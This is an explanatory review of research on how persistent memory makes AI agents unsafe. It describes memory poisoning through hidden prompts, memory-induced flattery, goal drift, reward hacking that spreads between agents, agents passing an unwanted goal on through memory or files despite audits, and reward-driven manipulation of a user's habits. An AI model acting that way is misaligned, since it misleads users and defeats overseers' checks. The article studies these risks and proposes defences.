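Memory is useful because something an agent stores once can affect what it does much later, but stored mistakes can do the same. If an assistant misreads a web page and stores what it misread, the mistake can come back in any later conversation, whereas without memory it would end with the current one. If a wrong entry has a 5% chance each week of affecting something the assistant does, there is a 93% chance that it does so at least once in a year.

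Ding and colleagues point out that this weakens the usual safety checks. For an agent that resets after every task, developers can check that the current prompt is clean and that the agent has permission for each action. Those checks miss a fault already in storage. Besides informing answers, a stored entry can fill in the details of a purchase or keep a login working after the user meant it to lapse.

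### From a click to a contract

In a hypothetical example from Microsoft (2026), a company's finance chief clicks a button on a blog post to summarise the page with AI. The button also contains a hidden instruction to remember a certain cloud-computing firm as the best one to recommend, and the assistant stores that instruction. Weeks later, the finance chief asks the assistant to compare cloud providers. It strongly recommends that firm, and the company signs a contract worth millions.

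A filter that examined only the second conversation would find nothing wrong, because the harmful text arrived weeks earlier.

Ding and colleagues propose six questions, which they call axes, to ask about any item in an agent's persistent state. For this entry, the right answers could have prevented the harm:

| Axis | Question | A safe answer for the planted entry |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What permits it to influence an action? | Nothing, because the user never asked for it |
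| Scope | Which users and tasks may it affect? | Only the summary of that blog post |
| Mutability | Can it change or lapse? | It lapses unless the user confirms it |
| Provenance | Where did it come from? | A web page |
| Recoverability | Can the system undo its effects? | The system can list every answer that used it |
| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment? | Weak evidence, since it is an advertiser's claim |

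The axes overlap. For example, an assistant can't judge an entry's authority without knowing where it came from.

### Entries planted by outsiders

Companies already try to plant entries like this. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 real companies promoting themselves, in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Microsoft doesn't say how many of these attempts succeeded. It reports that results varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer occurred.

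A user may not notice a planted memory, because the assistant writes most memories itself. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 memories from real use, which found that the system had created 96% of them without the user's authorisation.

Memory can also become unsafe without an attacker. Ding and colleagues describe research on how routine interactions can gradually weaken an agent's habit of asking for confirmation. For example, if a user approves forty small payments in a row, the agent might store the lesson that it doesn't need to ask her.

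### Old facts that override new ones

An entry can be true when the assistant writes it and harmful later. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) tests how assistants handle changes that users imply but never state. In one example, a user says she cycles to work every day, and months later mentions that she has broken her leg. The researchers hid 400 such pairs of remarks in histories of up to 150,000 tokens and asked about each pair in three ways. For the cyclist, they asked directly whether she still cycled to work, requested a bicycle maintenance plan "since" she rode every day, and simply asked for a commuting plan.

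Some changes affected the stored fact directly, as when a user who lived in Seattle set up utilities for a flat in Portland. Others had a knock-on effect, like the broken leg. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the existing systems. CUPMem is the researchers' own memory system, running on the much weaker GPT-4o mini:

| System and kind of change | Asked directly | Question assumes the old fact | Ordinary request |
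|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, knock-on | 69% | 14% | 55% |
| CUPMem, direct | 91% | 78% | 32% |
| CUPMem, knock-on | 89% | 75% | 43% |

Gemini usually recognised a change when asked about it, but went along with most questions that assumed the old fact.

Better search would not solve the whole problem. LightMem, the best existing memory system in the test, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions but still got most of those wrong. When new evidence arrived, LightMem often found the related old entries but marked only 3.3% of them for updating.

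When CUPMem stores a new remark, it looks for older entries that the remark might affect, including indirectly, and decides whether to keep each one, replace it, mark it as stale or mark the current state as unknown. This raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. However, CUPMem did worse than Gemini on ordinary requests, which are probably what an assistant receives most often.

Even after a fact is explicitly updated, an assistant may still use the old version. In *StaleBench*, similarity search returned the outdated version of a real fact, such as a cyclist's former team, 53% of the time. As in the MERIT tests, models in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) sometimes received both versions and still chose the obsolete one. That paper tested only two open models, however, and its obsolete facts often matched what the models had learned in training. The TEPA experiments showed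 that an agent that acts on an outdated entry can do worse than one with no memory.

### More flattery

A model is sycophantic when it favours agreeing with the user over being accurate. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, had a simulated user express a mistaken view on science, medicine or a moral question, then put a related question to the model. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any history switched to the user's wrong answer. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

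| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The conversation itself had little effect, so most of the harm came from how the memory systems shortened it. They tended to keep the user's belief and drop the assistant's correction. On moral questions, Mem0's sycophancy rate was about the same whether the assistant had supported the user's view (43.7%) or argued against it (42.1%). But if the user then admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9%. Storing the assistant's side of the conversation also reduced sycophancy.

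The effect may be larger on moral questions because a model can treat a stored moral view as a preference to respect, while a mistaken belief about chemistry is a factual error.

Real users' histories can have a similar effect. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then asked models for advice on personal disputes and measured how often the models found no fault with the person asking. When the models had a participant's memory profile, that rate rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It didn't change significantly for the newer GPT 5.1, so the problem isn't inevitable.

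Part of the effect may not depend on knowing the user, since Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after synthetic conversations that weren't from any participant. Neither study followed one person for months to see whether flattery keeps growing. The nearest evidence is that models' political explanations moved towards a participant's views only when the models had inferred those views correctly.

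Memories besides beliefs also cause flattery. *PersistBench* (2026) also tests memories about a user's identity and claimed expertise. For example, a model might accept bad investment advice because its record describes the user as a financial expert.

### Goals that drift

An agent can have accurate memories and still lose track of its goal. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two ways this happens. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from the later context, perhaps because a summary left it out. In binding drift, the goal is still present, but the agent connects it to the wrong thing. For example, a user might tell an agent to cancel her Leeds hotel and keep the one in Singapore, and 300 steps later it cancels the Singapore hotel. Repeating the goal at every step would help with commitment drift. To help with binding drift, the harness could store the booking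 number with the instruction.

An agent can also pick up goal drift from another agent's history. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise profits for a simulated hedge fund. Recent models kept to that goal under pressure to abandon it. But when they continued from the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted its behaviour instead of returning to the goal. Tests that start with an empty history would not detect this problem.

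Repeated summarising loses details, and it can also make a recorded preference stronger or weaker, as *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes. "Usually takes the train" might become "prefers trains" and then "won't fly", even though the user never changed her mind.

Stored experience can also weaken a model's safety training. In one test in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), models sometimes behaved unsafely when they had memories of past tasks, but never without them. Agents also exploited simple rules that had coincided with past success. For instance, a customer-service agent might notice that refunds lead to good ratings and start offering unnecessary refunds. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) argues that such drift often reinforces itself, since each success with a shortcut gives the agent another reason to use it.

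### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share a record can learn bad behaviour from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which correct code failed one faulty test. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

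When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the team's record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheats in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission, and that any visible cheat shows agents a method that works. A shared record of failures can keep agents from repeating a dead end in a proof, but it can also teach them how to cheat.

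The habit carried over to new work mainly within the same conversation. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's written notes, the figure was 39%.

Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record hadn't marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it had. In a separate experiment, one cheating agent led 61 of 80 others to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

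Most of these figures come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates may differ for other work.

### Can learning change an agent's aims?

Developers test how a model behaves before they release it, but an agent with memory keeps learning afterwards. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Seth Herd argues that new beliefs can change how an agent applies its aims. For example, an agent trained to be helpful and honest towards people might later conclude that some AI systems count as people. If it stores that conclusion, it will apply the same aim to those systems too. Herd compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning where meat comes from.

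Most of what an agent learns won't change its aims, but according to Herd, developers can't neatly separate the learning that does from the learning that makes the agent useful. He doesn't assume that the change would be bad, since an agent that reflected on its values might make them more coherent, which could help or harm people.

Memory kept in plain text has an advantage over changed weights because people can read and correct it. A commenter on Herd's essay pointed out that ChatGPT users could edit, clear or disable its memory file. But correction works only if someone recognises the harmful entry, and a belief about who counts as a person might look harmless in a list of 500 notes.

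*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) partly tests the reply by giving an agent an unwanted goal and checking whether it passes that goal to later agents through memory. The agent did so in 71% of runs with no defence, and in 34% when another model audited the memory. Removing the memory tool reduced the rate only to 11%, because agents used ordinary files instead. The experiment shows that a goal can survive inspection, but because the researchers supplied the goal, it doesn't show how often agents develop one themselves. *SEABench* (2026) studies that question by testing whether an agent's own updates, made under realistic pressure from users and without an attacker, lead to unsafe behaviour later.

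### An assistant that changes its user

An agent can earn more reward by predicting a person better or by making her easier to satisfy. Suppose an assistant earns a reward whenever a user accepts its suggestion for dinner. The user likes variety and accepts 60% of its suggestions. If the assistant suggested the same three restaurants for a month, she would accept only 40% that month, but she would form a habit and accept 90% afterward.

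An assistant rewarded for each month separately would keep offering variety, because a 60% acceptance rate is better than 40%. Over a year, however, the narrow suggestions would average 86%, so an assistant rewarded for the whole year would have a reason to narrow her tastes. Training reinforces whatever increases the total reward, so the assistant could learn to manipulate her without being programmed to. A long record would help it find out which suggestions change her habits. Its predictions would also look better, because it would have changed the behaviour it was predicting.

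This is inferred from how reward works and has not been measured. The studies of flattery show that memory can make models tell people what they want to hear, but none of them tested a model that was rewarded for changing people over months.

Designers could reward only short-term results, but that would weaken the assistant's incentive to help with a ten-week course. They could instead judge the assistant by goals the user set at the start. That would suit someone who has asked for help to stop smoking, but she would need a way to revise the goals when she changes her mind for her own reasons.

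### Privacy and deletion

A record can reveal things the user never stated. After two weeks of conversations, 71% of participants in the study by Jain and colleagues rated GPT 4.1 Mini's inferences about their political views as at least somewhat accurate, and 45% rated Claude Sonnet 4's that way. An assistant that doesn't store political opinions could therefore still store enough other material to infer them.

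The provider, an employer's administrators and colleagues who share a workspace may be able to read a record. Even someone who can't open it may learn some of what it contains from the assistant's answers. Ding and colleagues describe an attack that uses about thirty ordinary questions to work out whether a store contains a particular document.

An assistant can misuse a memory even when it has permission to read it. A user might tell her assistant about an illness so that it can find her a doctor. If it later drafts an email to her manager about a missed deadline, it shouldn't mention the illness, even though she owns both the record and the email account. Researchers use the term contextual integrity for the principle that information should move only in ways that suit the setting in which someone shared it.

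If a user deletes a conversation about her divorce, a summary may still contain the line "free at weekends, when the children are with their father". Ding and colleagues list embeddings, cached prompts and learned skills as other places where deleted material can remain. They also note that ChatGPT users have to delete memories, chats, files and data in connected apps separately.

To delete everything derived from a source, the system needs to know which entries it made from that source. Ding and colleagues describe a design that withdraws every entry derived from a deleted source, then restores only the ones it can validate. This depends on links between entries and sources, which many summarising systems don't keep. Deletion also conflicts with one way of making agents accountable, which is to keep a log that nobody can alter. Such a log is good for finding out who planted an entry, but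 nobody can erase an entry from it on request.

### Source, expiry and permission

Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on persistent state by the operations they covered. Retrieval appeared in 269 and writing in 200, compared with 88 for auditing, 66 for forgetting and 27 for rollback. The researchers searched specifically for work on control and recovery, so their search probably didn't cause the imbalance, though they say their collection isn't a complete count. Some of the imbalance could be reasonable, because a wrong music preference hardly needs a recovery system, but the researchers are concerned with state that can cause serious harm.

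Recording the source of every entry helps a person trace a mistake, but it doesn't show whether the entry is still true. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) describes a case where an agent inherits a one-line memory based on a record from day 31. A new record replaces the old one on day 68, and the agent must make a decision on day 79. The memory still cites its source correctly, but it doesn't show that the source has been replaced. The agent finds the new record only if it uses one of its limited checks on that entry.

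An expiry date would force a check, but a single date can't suit both a short trip and a lifelong allergy.

Another remedy is to limit what a memory can authorise. Ding and colleagues describe systems in which the user's stated intention can narrow an agent's permissions but never widen them, and others that check again just before the agent acts. Such systems could stop an old note from triggering a payment. They wouldn't have stopped the biased advice to the finance chief, because the assistant needed no special permission to recommend a supplier, and people signed the contract.

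Showing users summaries of what is remembered helps if they read them and recognise what is wrong. Ding and colleagues cite interviews with users who only partly understood how memory worked and wanted to review, edit and delete individual entries. The interviews support giving users better controls, but don't measure how many harmful entries they would catch.

### Undoing and stopping

Deleting a bad entry doesn't undo what the agent has already done because of it. To make those actions reversible, the system has to record which memories influenced each one. If the owner of the joinery workshop found a false supplier address, for instance, she could see from this record that the assistant had used it for two orders and one payment.

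Rolling an agent back to an earlier state can cause new harm. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and then crashes, and the harness restores its state from before the payment. The agent writes the request again in slightly different words, so the bank treats it as new and the firm pays twice. The harness can prevent this by keeping a separate record of irreversible actions and giving the agent the earlier result instead of resending the request. None of the 435 works reported how often recovery succeeded after stored state had become corrupted, or what resources it required.

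Stopping a persistent agent is also harder than closing a program, because scheduled tasks may restart it and other agents may still hold permissions it gave them. Ding and colleagues describe a design in which those permissions expire within a fixed time once the parent agent stops sending a signal.

Another design limits the number of actions instead of the time. If a permission lasts for 60 seconds after the user withdraws it, an agent that acts ten times a second could take 600 more actions. With a limit of 20 actions, it could take only 20, however fast it worked. Mathematical proofs support both designs, but they can't cover a password that the agent has copied somewhere outside the permission system.

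### A pilot test of control

Ding and colleagues also built a pilot test called the Always-On Evaluation Protocol. They send a memory system a series of events, such as a user setting a billing address, a restart that repeats the instruction, a colleague proposing a different address, and the user asking for deletion. They then ask the system neutral questions and check its answers with fixed rules.

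The protocol has two scores. One covers duties the system must carry out, such as recording a deletion or blocking an action whose permission has lapsed. The other covers checks for leaks, such as a deleted address reappearing. A single score would be misleading, because a system that stores nothing can't leak anything.

| System | Duties met | Leak checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Program that applies the protocol's rules | 15 of 15 | 41 of 41 |
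| No memory | 0 of 15 | 41 of 41 |
| Stored text, with any of three ways of supplying it | 7 of 15 | 40 of 41 |
| Mem0, run locally | 3 of 15 | 36 of 41 |

The three stored-text systems scored the same, although one used the most recent events, one used all events, and one searched by similarity. All three usually detected from the text that the user had deleted something. None kept a record of which permissions were current, so better retrieval couldn't supply that information. Mem0 did worse because its extraction step dropped details about permission and source.

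The top-scoring program follows the test's own rules, so its score shows only that a system can meet all the duties. The pilot had nine scenarios and used small models with three to eight billion parameters, so its results can't be used to rank commercial products. Ding and colleagues haven't yet added the missing permission, deletion and source fields to an ordinary memory system and rerun the test. That experiment would show whether existing products need a few more labels on each entry or a different way of storing memories.
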